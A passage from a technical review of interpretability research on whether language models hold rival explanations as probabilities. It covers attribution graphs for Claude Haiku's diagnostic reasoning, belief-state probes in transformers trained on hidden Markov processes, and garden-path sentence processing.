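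It also passes the second check, that someone can read the hypothesis out of the network before the answer. The graph traces the computation behind the answer, before Haiku has written anything about preeclampsia. This depends on people having labelled the features correctly. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake by testing every pair of numbers up to 99, but nobody can test every possible patient that way.

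The study improves most on an ordinary probe in the third check, that the hypothesis affects the output. Inhibiting the features changed the answer, and the new answer, decreased appetite, makes sense if biliary disease was the next candidate. This is better evidence than the effect on the other features, because Lindsey and colleagues' method of intervention guarantees some of the changes inside the network. But decreased appetite accompanies many illnesses. A more specific sign of gallbladder trouble, such as pain after fatty meals, would have pointed more clearly to the rival diagnosis. And if the inhibition covered the whole group of features, it may have removed some information about the symptoms along with the diagnosis.

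Inhibiting the preeclampsia features only shows that Haiku's answer depended on them. It would be more convincing to replace them with the features for a third disease and see whether Haiku asks about a sign of that disease. If it did, that would show that the answer follows whichever diagnosis is present. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of swap in a simpler case. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they inhibited the features for Texas and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento".

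The Dallas graph contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like this on almost every prompt they examined. So even when there is a clear path through preeclampsia, the symptoms could also support "visual disturbances" directly. The study is therefore best read as showing that the diagnosis contributed to the answer.

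### Three more patients

The paper has three shorter diagnostic examples, and they make the picture less tidy.

In one case, a 35-year-old woman has had an unusually severe headache since she was at the gym that morning, and Haiku suggests asking about neck stiffness. Features for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, support this answer. Features for symptoms of meningitis are also active, although meningitis is not very likely here, and part of their input comes from the haemorrhage features. Both diseases can cause a stiff neck, so the meningitis features may be active only because they are related to the leading diagnosis. An active disease feature therefore does not necessarily represent a candidate explanation. There is better evidence that the biliary features in the pregnant patient's case do, since the answer that replaced "visual disturbances" fits biliary disease.

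A prompt describes a 24-year-old woman with a fever, a severe headache, confusion, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Haiku's response is to suggest asking about a rash, with the explanation that a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other causes. Lindsey and colleagues describe a simpler path, in which features for neck stiffness activate features for meningitis, which support "rash". A typical symptom of the leading diagnosis often also distinguishes it from the others, so a model can produce a good discriminating question without comparing diagnoses.

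The hardest case to interpret describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure are active and receive input from the features for breathlessness and swelling. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, are also active, but they receive only weak input from the listed symptoms. Both groups support the answer "chest".

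Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about here, because acute coronary syndrome typically causes severe chest pain and heart failure less often does. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether Haiku was comparing how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, or whether it mattered that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. Chest pain would also rank first if the network simply added up the symptoms associated with every active disease.

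A patient with two about equally likely diagnoses could separate these possibilities if both diseases usually cause one symptom and only one of them usually causes another. Adding up support would favour the shared symptom, which is almost useless for telling the diseases apart, while comparing the diagnoses would favour the other symptom. Lindsey and colleagues list finding cases with roughly equally weighted diagnoses among their open questions.

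Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that language models represent the information such a comparison needs. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, wrote pairs of prompts that repeat the same evidence word for word but ask about different causal claims. They trained linear probes on a late hidden state in three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the evidence favoured the claim, challenged it, left it unresolved or had no bearing on it, and did so better than classifiers that used only the text. Because the evidence was identical within each pair, favourable wording in the evidence can't account for the difference. But the models may not use this information when they answer, because probes show only that it can be read from the hidden state.

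### What a graph can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they acknowledge are a biased sample. The diagnostic prompts were also easy, with textbook symptoms and, in the main example, one diagnosis that was clearly the most likely. Real differential diagnosis is usually much more ambiguous. The preeclampsia case is good evidence that a language model can form an unstated diagnosis and use it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

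A failed search is hard to interpret too. In the same paper's study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme in about half of the poems. For the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. Likewise, if no disease feature turns up between the symptoms and the answer in a diagnosis, the disease may be hidden in an error node.

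The method fails on some prompts because it doesn't explain attention. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Many medical exam questions have this format, so this kind of graph is poorly suited to them. In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, that adds attention patterns to the graphs.

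The more serious gap for judging commitment is that the graphs normally include only active features. If the preeclampsia features had completely suppressed a third diagnosis, such as hepatitis, the hepatitis features would be inactive and missing from the graph. Researchers can add inactive features, but they have to guess which ones. So a graph tends to show the competing explanations that are still active and omit the ones that the network has ruled out.

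The transcoder may also hide how the network settles on an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a simpler type that copies each layer separately, using a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. The simpler type showed features for the city and the country reinforcing one another through several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps into features at the first layer, so the reinforcement no longer appeared in the graph. If two diagnoses competed over several layers of Haiku, the graph might show only the outcome.

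Interventions in the original model reveal some of these errors, but only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects look larger than typical ones. They also compared small changes in the copy with the same changes in the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over more layers. These differences can affect a path from symptoms to disease to further symptoms, because it has several steps.

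An intervention can also mislead when it leaves the answer unchanged. Queloz and Beckmann discuss GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which later components take over when researchers suppress one that copies a name into the answer. If a diagnosis had a similar backup, inhibiting one group of features might not change the answer even though those features normally help produce it. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several features with slightly different content. They think a graph of one inference justifies trusting the model only on this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

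Grouping features by hand leaves room for wishful interpretation, and researchers have begun to automate it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels and groups the features. The system ignores each feature's position and how the features influence one another, and it was tested on 15 reference graphs from a single model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another way of grouping features. Automatic groupings are easier to reproduce, but they can still put features for a symptom and features for a diagnosis in the same group.

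### Beyond single prompts

Other groups soon rebuilt the method for open models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for it. Researchers from five organisations reported on this work in a 2025 review that opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models with less interesting behaviour. They describe an attribution graph as an "execution trace" because it records one run of the network and doesn't directly give the general procedure. To learn how a model diagnoses preeclampsia in general, researchers would have to combine graphs from many patients.

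*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger medical study with better controls, but it does not use graphs. The researchers ran 8,617 hospital discharge summaries through eleven open models. Medical coders had already assigned each patient a diagnosis, which the researchers sorted into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features and directions for these categories in all eleven models.

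They also checked whether the features just respond to the names of diseases. They took the ten best features for each category, all of which are active on full notes from that category. In the Qwen models, only two or three of the ten were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and almost none were active on text about geography or sport. This suggests that the features respond to the clinical story. However, a bare diagnosis is only a few words long, so it gives the features much less to respond to. Discharge summaries also usually name the diagnosis, so on the first check this is weaker evidence than the preeclampsia case.

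The interventions are more informative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked the models to choose a category for each note and added the direction for the correct category to the hidden state. In Qwen3-8B-Base, this raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.376 to about 0.445. Adding random directions of the same strength produced roughly a third of that gain. Evidently a disturbance unrelated to the diagnosis can also change the answer, so the preeclampsia result would be easier to interpret with a similar control. In the six Gemma models, the gains were all below 0.02, and for two of them the uncertainty range included zero.

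Three of the models also wrote diagnoses in their own words. Steering towards the correct category produced one to two extra correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or slightly more, while steering towards a wrong category made the results worse. These effects are small but in the direction we would expect if the models use the categories.

The features were about equally easy to read at nearly every depth, but in the Qwen models steering worked best between about 60 and 85 percent of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering in that range moved the answer more than ten times as far as steering at other depths where the category was just as readable. A diagnosis may therefore be present for many layers before it has much influence on the answer.

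The categories are too broad to distinguish between heart failure and acute coronary syndrome in the case of the 45-year-old man, since both count as circulatory disease. Distinguishing between them would require features for individual diagnoses, tested with the same controls on notes that never name the disease.

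## Measuring whether rival explanations are kept as probabilities

When a language model reads a few lines about a tired man with swollen ankles, its features for heart failure and acute coronary syndrome may both become active. This could reflect a graded belief or just two associations, and no one knows the correct probabilities to compare the activations with. Researchers therefore generate the text themselves, from hidden causes that they control. They can then calculate the probabilities an ideal observer would assign after every symbol, and check whether the network's hidden states encode them.

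### A hidden cause with known probabilities

Such text usually comes from a hidden Markov process, in which one of a few hidden causes is active at any moment. At each step the process emits a symbol and the cause may change, with probabilities that depend only on the current cause. The observer sees only the symbols. (The literature calls the causes "hidden states", but they belong to the data, not the network.) Inferring the cause from the symbols is abduction on the probabilistic account, with all the hypotheses listed in advance.

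A process called Mess3 has three causes and three symbols, A, B and C. In one common version, the cause at each step stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.05. Cause 1 then emits A with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. Causes 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way.

A belief state is the probability distribution that an ideal observer, who knows all these numbers, would hold over the causes given the symbols so far. To update it, the observer first allows for a possible change of cause, then multiplies by how likely each cause makes the new symbol. As with the wet grass, dividing by the total, here the probability of the symbol, gives the posteriors:

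new belief in j = P(symbol | j) × Σ [belief in i × P(i changes to j)] ÷ P(symbol)

The sum runs over all the causes i. An observer who starts with a third on each cause and sees A arrives at 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next symbol is B, the update goes like this:

| | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible change of cause | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
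| Times the probability of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Cause 2 is now the most probable, but cause 1 is still plausible. If another A follows, the ideal observer again favours cause 1, with probability 0.86. A system that had committed to cause 2 after the B, and kept no record of the other causes, would give cause 1 only 0.37 and would still favour cause 2. The sequence A, B, A can therefore distinguish a system that keeps rival causes as probabilities from one that commits to a single cause.

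### Reading beliefs out of a transformer

A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that sum to one, with each corner standing for certainty about one cause. Each symbol updates the probabilities in its own way, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted one. The points that follow an A therefore form a shrunken copy of the entire pattern, as do those that follow a B or a C, and every copy contains copies of its own. The resulting fractal is a good test because it is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

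Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3 to predict the next symbol. It never saw the causes or the correct beliefs. They then ran every possible input through it, recorded the 64 numbers of the final residual stream, and used ordinary linear regression to find the map that came closest to the ideal observer's beliefs:

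belief ≈ W × hidden state + c

The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on a fifth of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from just any activity.

The Mess3 result might only reflect next-symbol prediction, because the network has to produce the next symbol's probabilities anyway, and the correct probabilities are enough to work out the belief state. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol but different later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect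 match) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). The network therefore keeps distinctions that it doesn't need for the next symbol but will need for later ones.

However, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the residual streams of every layer. By the final layer, the network only has to predict the next symbol, so it can drop information that doesn't affect that prediction. Someone who probed only the final layer could easily conclude that the network had discarded its rival hypotheses, when earlier layers still represented them.

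The regression also did not show that the network uses these beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They refitted the regression and used it to push the hidden state towards other beliefs. Bayes's rule determines how the next-symbol probabilities should then change, but they barely changed.

The fault was in the probe. Roughly speaking, regression gives each independent direction in the hidden state this weight:

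weight = covariance with the belief ÷ (variance + penalty)

Ordinary regression doesn't penalize large weights, so a tiny correlation can give an enormous weight to a direction in which activity hardly varies. One such direction held 92 percent of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression prevents this by penalizing large weights. With the penalty that gave the best steering, the probe read beliefs about 40 times less accurately, but steering error fell about a hundredfold. So the network does use a graded belief, but not along the directions where the probe reads it most accurately. Emneby and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in how Llama-2-7B, a real language model, represents people's birth years.

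### How attention approximates the update

The exact update works through the symbols one at a time, each step starting from the last belief. A transformer layer handles all positions at once and can't do this. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one-layer transformers do instead. Attention adds up a separate correction for each symbol:

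belief ≈ starting belief + Σ (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief)

Each correction shrinks by a constant factor for every step back, because the cause may have changed since. For the version of Mess3 above, the factor is 0.85. The attention weights in the trained networks followed this decay closely and hardly depended on which symbols came up.

For A followed by B, the formula gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, where the correct beliefs are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Probabilities can't be negative, and the MLP corrects this by warping the sum into something close to the correct belief. These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the formula describes real networks best when the symbols are less informative than these. Piotrowski and colleagues found two different fractals in the network, one after attention and one after the MLP, and the theory predicted both.

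They also correctly predicted that a network with one attention head would do badly if the cause changed so often that the factor became negative. An old symbol should then count for a cause at one step and against it at the next, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with two heads, which can push the prediction in opposite directions, learned the task.

This division matters for abduction because, in a sum of separate corrections, no clue can change how much another counts. Explaining away requires such a change, since the report about the sprinkler alters how strongly the wet grass supports rain. A network like this one would have to perform explaining away in the MLP or in a later layer, and a probe placed straight after the first attention step would miss it.

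Transformers also seem to tend to store probabilities for different causes separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) trained transformers on symbols that each combined the output of five hidden processes. Tracking every combination of causes would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, with a separate set of dimensions for each process. Even when the researchers linked the processes, so that tracking them separately lost information, the networks first learned to track them separately and added dimensions only with more training.

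Such beliefs, like the recognition network's separate outputs for rain and the sprinkler, don't record how the causes are linked. A partly trained network might therefore be accurate about each cause and still fail at explaining away.

### Graded answers from a three-valued state

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) used a set-up closer to diagnosis, in which one cause has two effects. The cause is either plus or minus, and each effect matches it with, say, probability 0.8. One plus effect makes a plus cause 80 percent likely, two make it 94 percent likely, and one of each leaves it at 50 percent. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two rival hypotheses' probabilities. Each plus effect adds 1.39 and each minus effect subtracts 1.39.

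Forty-five tiny transformers, with about 4,000 parameters each, were trained on several sets of symbols. For one set, the training data left out every case in which the network would have to infer the cause from both effects. The networks still handled these cases fairly well, though they gave too little weight to the two effects when they agreed.

Just after attention, the hidden state took only three values along the direction that represented the cause: plus, minus, or zero if the effects disagreed. Two plus effects gave the same value as one. The final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state, created the difference in strength by amplifying this direction more after two effects than after one. When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the hidden state along the direction, the predictions for the cause and for an effect not yet seen changed together, roughly as Bayes's rule requires.

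A probe at that point would find a single answer with no degree of confidence, which looks like commitment even though the network's output is graded. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained networks to output the exact posterior over five hidden causes. Small transformers came within about two percentage points of it. Mamba, another type of network, also did well, yet the hidden states in its final layer fell into five clusters, one for each cause. Clusters in a plot can mislead in the same way as the probe, so they are weak evidence that a network has settled on one hypothesis. It is safer to check the output when the evidence is mixed.

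### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses data closer to natural language than strings of As, Bs and Cs. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions, arranged in a ring. At each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. The documents read more or less like web text, but a hidden cause slightly affects the choice of words.

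An ideal observer can still calculate the correct beliefs, because Gemma reprocessed the visible text without steering at every token, so earlier steering left no trace except in the words. The observer works out how likely each token was under each direction, then applies the same update rule as for Mess3.

Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone, and fitted a ridge regression from its hidden states to the ideal observer's eight probabilities. On new documents, the regression had an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The direction with the highest predicted probability was the active one 58 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76 percent for the ideal observer, which has full access to Gemma's probabilities.

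The first control network, trained on unsteered text, had a low R² but identified the active direction more often than chance, presumably because the directions are ordinary features of language. The second was trained on text with the same eight directions, but in that text the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the ring documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and identified the active direction correctly 52 percent of the time.

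So most of what the probe reads requires only recognising which direction has been tilting the recent words, without any information about the ring. The remaining 0.08 probably comes from having learned which directions can come next. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction, where that information is useless. This supports the view that the network combines evidence with a learned expectation, as Bayes's rule requires. It doesn't show that the network uses the result, because Jerpelea did not test the beliefs by intervention.

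### Why near-certainty looks like commitment

Jerpelea attributes the second control's good score to the posterior approaching a one and seven zeros during a long stretch with one direction. A network that stored only its best guess would match such a posterior very well. But the ideal observer is right 76 percent of the time, so the average probability it gives its best guess must also be 0.76. It is therefore often unsure, and a graded belief differs from a best guess only in those places. An R² computed over the whole text combines them with the places where the observer is nearly certain.

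The same thing happens in Mess3. After a long run of As, the belief in cause 1 levels off at about 0.989, with about 0.005 on each rival, which is almost at the corner of the triangle. But the observer has not discarded the rivals, and after just two Bs the belief in cause 2 is 0.88. So a rapid change of answer doesn't prove an earlier commitment either.

Testing a network at the corner wouldn't help much. A network that had set both rivals to zero would give cause 1 a probability of 0.59 after one B, against 0.57 for the ideal observer. The values are close because the cause can change at any step, so the rivals receive some probability whether or not the network had kept them.

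Better cases to test are a sequence such as A, B, A, where the belief is split when the new evidence arrives, and a cause that can't change, like last night's rain. If rain has probability 0.99 and the sprinkler 0.01, evidence that favours the sprinkler by 99 to 1 makes them equal. But if the sprinkler has probability zero, no evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies the existing probability. To reconsider the sprinkler, the network would have to go back to the original clues and infer the cause again.

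A readable posterior also doesn't rule out a separate selection step. A later layer could act only on the most probable cause while a probe could still read all the probabilities from the residual stream. In the networks of Emneby and colleagues and of Mohammadpour and Franke, steering the belief gradually changed the output gradually, so a selection step can't have decided the output. But these networks only had to predict symbols, and hedging is the best policy for that. A model that has to name one diagnosis must choose at some point, and the chosen word then becomes part of its input.

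### Models trained on real text

Nearly all the clean results above come from small networks trained on artificial data. Large pretrained models can handle such data too. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve of them sequences from 75 hidden Markov processes. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process. But none of the methods the researchers used for comparison matched the models in every case.

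The same researchers trained a small transformer on one process and found that it applied fixed weights to roughly the last eight symbols and kept no running belief. Old symbols matter little in that process, so this shortcut predicts almost as well as the full update, and a probe could probably read approximate beliefs from the network. Being able to read a belief from a network is therefore poor evidence that the network computed it by updating an earlier one.

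*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, on lists of random numbers. The first thousand numbers averaged 300, and the rest averaged 700. After the switch, the model's predictions soon centred on the new value, but they became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This temporary widening looks like real uncertainty about what was producing the numbers.

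The hidden states for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers steered the model in a straight line from 300 towards 700, its predictions at the halfway point were centred on 500 but much too widely spread. Steering along the curve mostly avoided this. An experimenter who steers a model halfway between two explanations could likewise make it vaguer than it would normally be, and mistake that vagueness for a graded belief.

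Beliefs that researchers did not build into a network are harder to find. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape. Separate features that are active in different contexts can also produce such a shape, so Levinson checked whether the position within it predicted the next words better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

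The group that responded best to steering seems to track grammatical person (I, you or they). It passed the steering test only near the corners of the triangle and failed in the middle, where a mixture of hypotheses would matter most, so it is weak evidence for graded belief in particular. A failed search would also be hard to interpret. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks can encode beliefs in far fewer dimensions than the obvious list of causes would need, so their beliefs may not be probabilities over the causes that an investigator writes down.

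In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary prose, without a correct posterior to compare against. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Then they ran the stories again without the questions and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the hidden states. On new stories, probes at layer 9 had a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the hidden states carry this information even when the model isn't asked for a rating.

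The ratings follow the plot. In one story, happiness drops when the hero falls into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures further down, and both reverse when he rescues them. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as a trajectory through a "conceptual belief space" in which related emotions lie close together. Steering changed the trajectory but also affected neighbouring emotions, so pushing towards sadness raised anger too. When Bigelow and colleagues used the probes' own directions, steering at one layer had no effect because later layers corrected for it, so they had to steer at seven layers together.

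These gradual trajectories don't clearly show that the model assigns probabilities to rival explanations. An average sadness rating of 5 could mean that the model splits its probability between 0 and 10, or that it puts nearly all of it on 5. Happiness and sadness also aren't rival explanations, since a story can be both happy and sad. A better test would use a detective story with two suspects, only one of whom did it, or an ambiguous sentence with two incompatible readings. After each clue in the detective story, the experimenter could ask the model who did it, and check whether a suspect's probability can rise again after falling.

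## Testing whether one interpretation excludes the other

Some sentences and pictures fit two readings that can't both be right. They are good tests of whether a network commits to an explanation, because the experimenter knows both readings in advance and knows that they compete. When patients' symptoms activated features for two diseases, it was less clear that the diseases competed, since a person can have both. The experimenter gives the network the ambiguous input, looks for each reading in the hidden states, and checks whether removing either one changes the output.

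The results mean little without controls. Some controls fit only one interpretation and show what the network's activity looks like when the input is unambiguous. Others contain both things, such as a picture of a duck next to a rabbit. If the network names only one animal in that picture too, then naming only one in an ambiguous picture is not evidence that it has excluded the other interpretation.

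Both readings also have to be available to the network. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the example of a question that could refer to either of two *Jungle Book* films. A model that has learned about only one of the films will give a single answer without having rejected the other reading. Larger models tended to find more of the valid answers, so a small model may give a single answer only because it never learned the others.

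### Sentences that lead the reader astray

A garden-path sentence suggests one structure at first and turns out to have another. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the object of "signed", but it could also be the subject of a new clause. If the next word is "was", only the second reading is possible, and readers slow down.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, gave 72 such fragments to two language models, the very small Pythia-70m and the larger Gemma-2-2B. After "signed the bill", a comma fits the usual reading and "was" fits the other, so the probabilities of these two tokens show roughly which reading the model favours. For the controls, they changed one word, using either "rejected", which needs an object and so allows only the usual reading, or "arrived", which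 can't take one and so allows only the other.

The controls moved both models' predictions in the right direction. But "arrived" only brought Pythia to nearly equal probabilities for the two continuations, perhaps because writers normally put a comma after the verb in such a sentence. For the later analysis, Hanna and Mueller dropped fragments like "The woman brought the mail", a third of the total, because the models gave little probability to either continuation. That left 24 fragments like the one about the politician and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song", which could continue with "was too long".

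They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features behind each model's preference. A feature's score estimates how much the preference would change if the feature were absent:

effect ≈ activity × average slope of the preference

The slope is how fast the preference changes with the feature's activity, averaged over ten steps between zero and the actual value. In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for the politician's type of sentence and 155 for the guitarist's. Most of those in the early layers respond to single words, including "the", which shouldn't favour either reading but had some effect. In the later layers, some features respond to grammatical subjects, others to objects, and others to the ends of clauses.

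To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the end-of-clause features to match. Pythia's preference switched from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The original intervention also worked on nearly 8,000 more sentences of each type.

Most of the active features favoured one reading, but some favoured the other. In Pythia's later layers, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous fragments. Hanna and Mueller had selected features by their estimated effect on the output, so the weaker reading was also influencing the output. Under the fourth check, a network has committed only if it suppresses the rival readings, so Pythia had not committed at this point in the sentence.

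This result should be read with caution because Hanna and Mueller treat any activity above zero as meaningful, on the grounds that most features are inactive on most text. A stricter test would compare this activity with activity on the one-reading controls, where the features for the impossible reading should be inactive. They did make this comparison for a second kind of evidence, a probe that estimates the probability of each grammatical structure. The probe gave both readings some probability on the ambiguous fragments, but it usually did so on the controls as well, so it provides little evidence about whether Pythia keeps a rival reading that is still possible.

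The features also cover only part of the computation. Hanna and Mueller measure the coverage by deleting everything outside the selected set, which they call a circuit (apart from the earliest layers, which they leave in):

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no features) ÷ (preference with all features − preference with no features)

A circuit that fully accounts for the preference scores 1. These are the actual scores:

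| Model | "Signed the bill" type | "Knew the song" type |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

A score of 3.48 means that the circuit produces a preference more than three times as strong as the whole model's, probably because it lacks many features that reduce that preference. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. So the study is decent evidence that features for both readings are active and matter, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gives each reading.

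### After the ambiguity is resolved

People sometimes keep the wrong reading even after finishing the sentence. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed him the chicken. Hanna and Mueller looked for two ways a model might recover from a wrong reading. It could repair its first reading by reusing the features for subjects and objects, or reanalyse the sentence and build new grammatical features.

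They found little sign of either. Pythia was useless for this test because it tended to give the same answer to every question. Gemma answered 83 percent of the comprehension questions correctly for one sentence type and 71 percent for the other. But the features behind these answers hardly overlapped with those that had predicted the next word (0 and 0.2 percent), and changing the next-word features barely affected accuracy. Many of the features behind the answers were not grammatical. For example, some that favoured "Yes" also respond to phrases like "Of course".

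The circuits are so incomplete that the missing features could easily include a repair mechanism. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network uses one internal hypothesis for every purpose. The features that determine whether it predicts "was" as the next word may have little to do with how it later answers a question about the same sentence.

The design of these models also limits how they can repair an interpretation. A language model that reads from left to right never changes the hidden state at an earlier position, so the word "was" can't alter what is stored at "bill". A probe at "bill" will therefore find the same mixture of readings however the sentence ends, and any correction has to appear at later positions.

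### Do language models keep more readings than people do?

Garden-path sentences slow people down far more than language models predict. Researchers usually measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset", where someone fed lamb to the girl. Readers take over 300 milliseconds longer on the three words starting at "was" than in the unambiguous "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset". For GPT-2, the ambiguity adds about 4 bits of surprisal. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds more reading time, so GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

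One possible explanation is that language models keep more readings alive. A model that considers several parses (grammatical analyses) predicts the next word by averaging over them:

P(word) = Σ P(word | parse) × P(parse)

Suppose the usual reading has probability 0.8 and gives the next word a probability of 0.004, while the other reading has probability 0.2 and gives it 0.5. If the network keeps both readings, the word has probability 0.103 and a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If it has already committed to the usual reading, the word has probability 0.004 and a surprisal of 8 bits, so committing early raises the surprisal of a word that fits the other reading.

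In *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) studied a system that keeps a fixed number, N, of possible readings of a sentence. After each word, it draws a new set of N from the old one, favouring readings that predicted the word well. An unlikely reading can drop out by chance, and it then never returns. By their figures, when N = 5, a reading with probability 0.2 is missing from the first draw about a third of the time.

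They proved that such a system has higher surprisal on average than one that keeps every reading, and their approximations show that the penalty grows fastest when the sentence turns out to have the unlikely reading. It also grows with the length of the ambiguous stretch, even if the extra words carry no information about the structure. Each extra word adds roughly

(variance of the word's probability across readings ÷ its squared mean) ÷ 2N

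in natural-log units. With the probabilities above and N = 25, that comes to about 0.1 bits per extra word if the unlikely reading is right. If the likely reading had been right, it would be under 0.01. A system that keeps every reading has no such penalty.

This suggests testing a network, without access to its hidden states, by lengthening the ambiguous stretch with neutral words and measuring whether the correction becomes more surprising. A positive result wouldn't identify the mechanism, because units that inhibit each other, as in Thagard's ECHO, can also strengthen the leading reading over time. Truly neutral words are also hard to find. Maina-Kilaas and Levy mention that an earlier study of recurrent networks found more difficulty after shorter ambiguous stretches.

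Nobody can directly set the number of parses in GPT-2, so Timkey and colleagues tested the explanation with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict each word together with an explicit parse. They varied the number of parses the networks kept after each word from 1 to 1,000, and compared the predictions with reading times from 2,000 people. In one condition they removed every parse with the correct reading, which forced the network to take the garden-path reading. In another they always kept a correct parse.

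Keeping fewer parses made the garden-path effect larger, and the effect peaked at between 2 and 10 parses. With a single parse, the networks did badly on all the sentences, so the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous ones shrank. Even the largest effects were far smaller than the human ones. This was also true in the forced condition, because the networks still treated "was" as fairly acceptable under a reading that makes it ungrammatical. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people's extra delay comes from a separate step of reanalysis.

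The forced condition is the most useful part of the study for testing commitment, because its networks had no trace of the correct reading and still reacted mildly to the correction. A mild reaction is therefore poor evidence that a language model kept both readings.

Counting hypotheses isn't reliable either, because a network could keep hundreds of them after losing the only rival that matters. Quite often, all 1,000 parses resolved the crucial ambiguity the same way and differed only in other details, such as whether another phrase would follow "the lamb".

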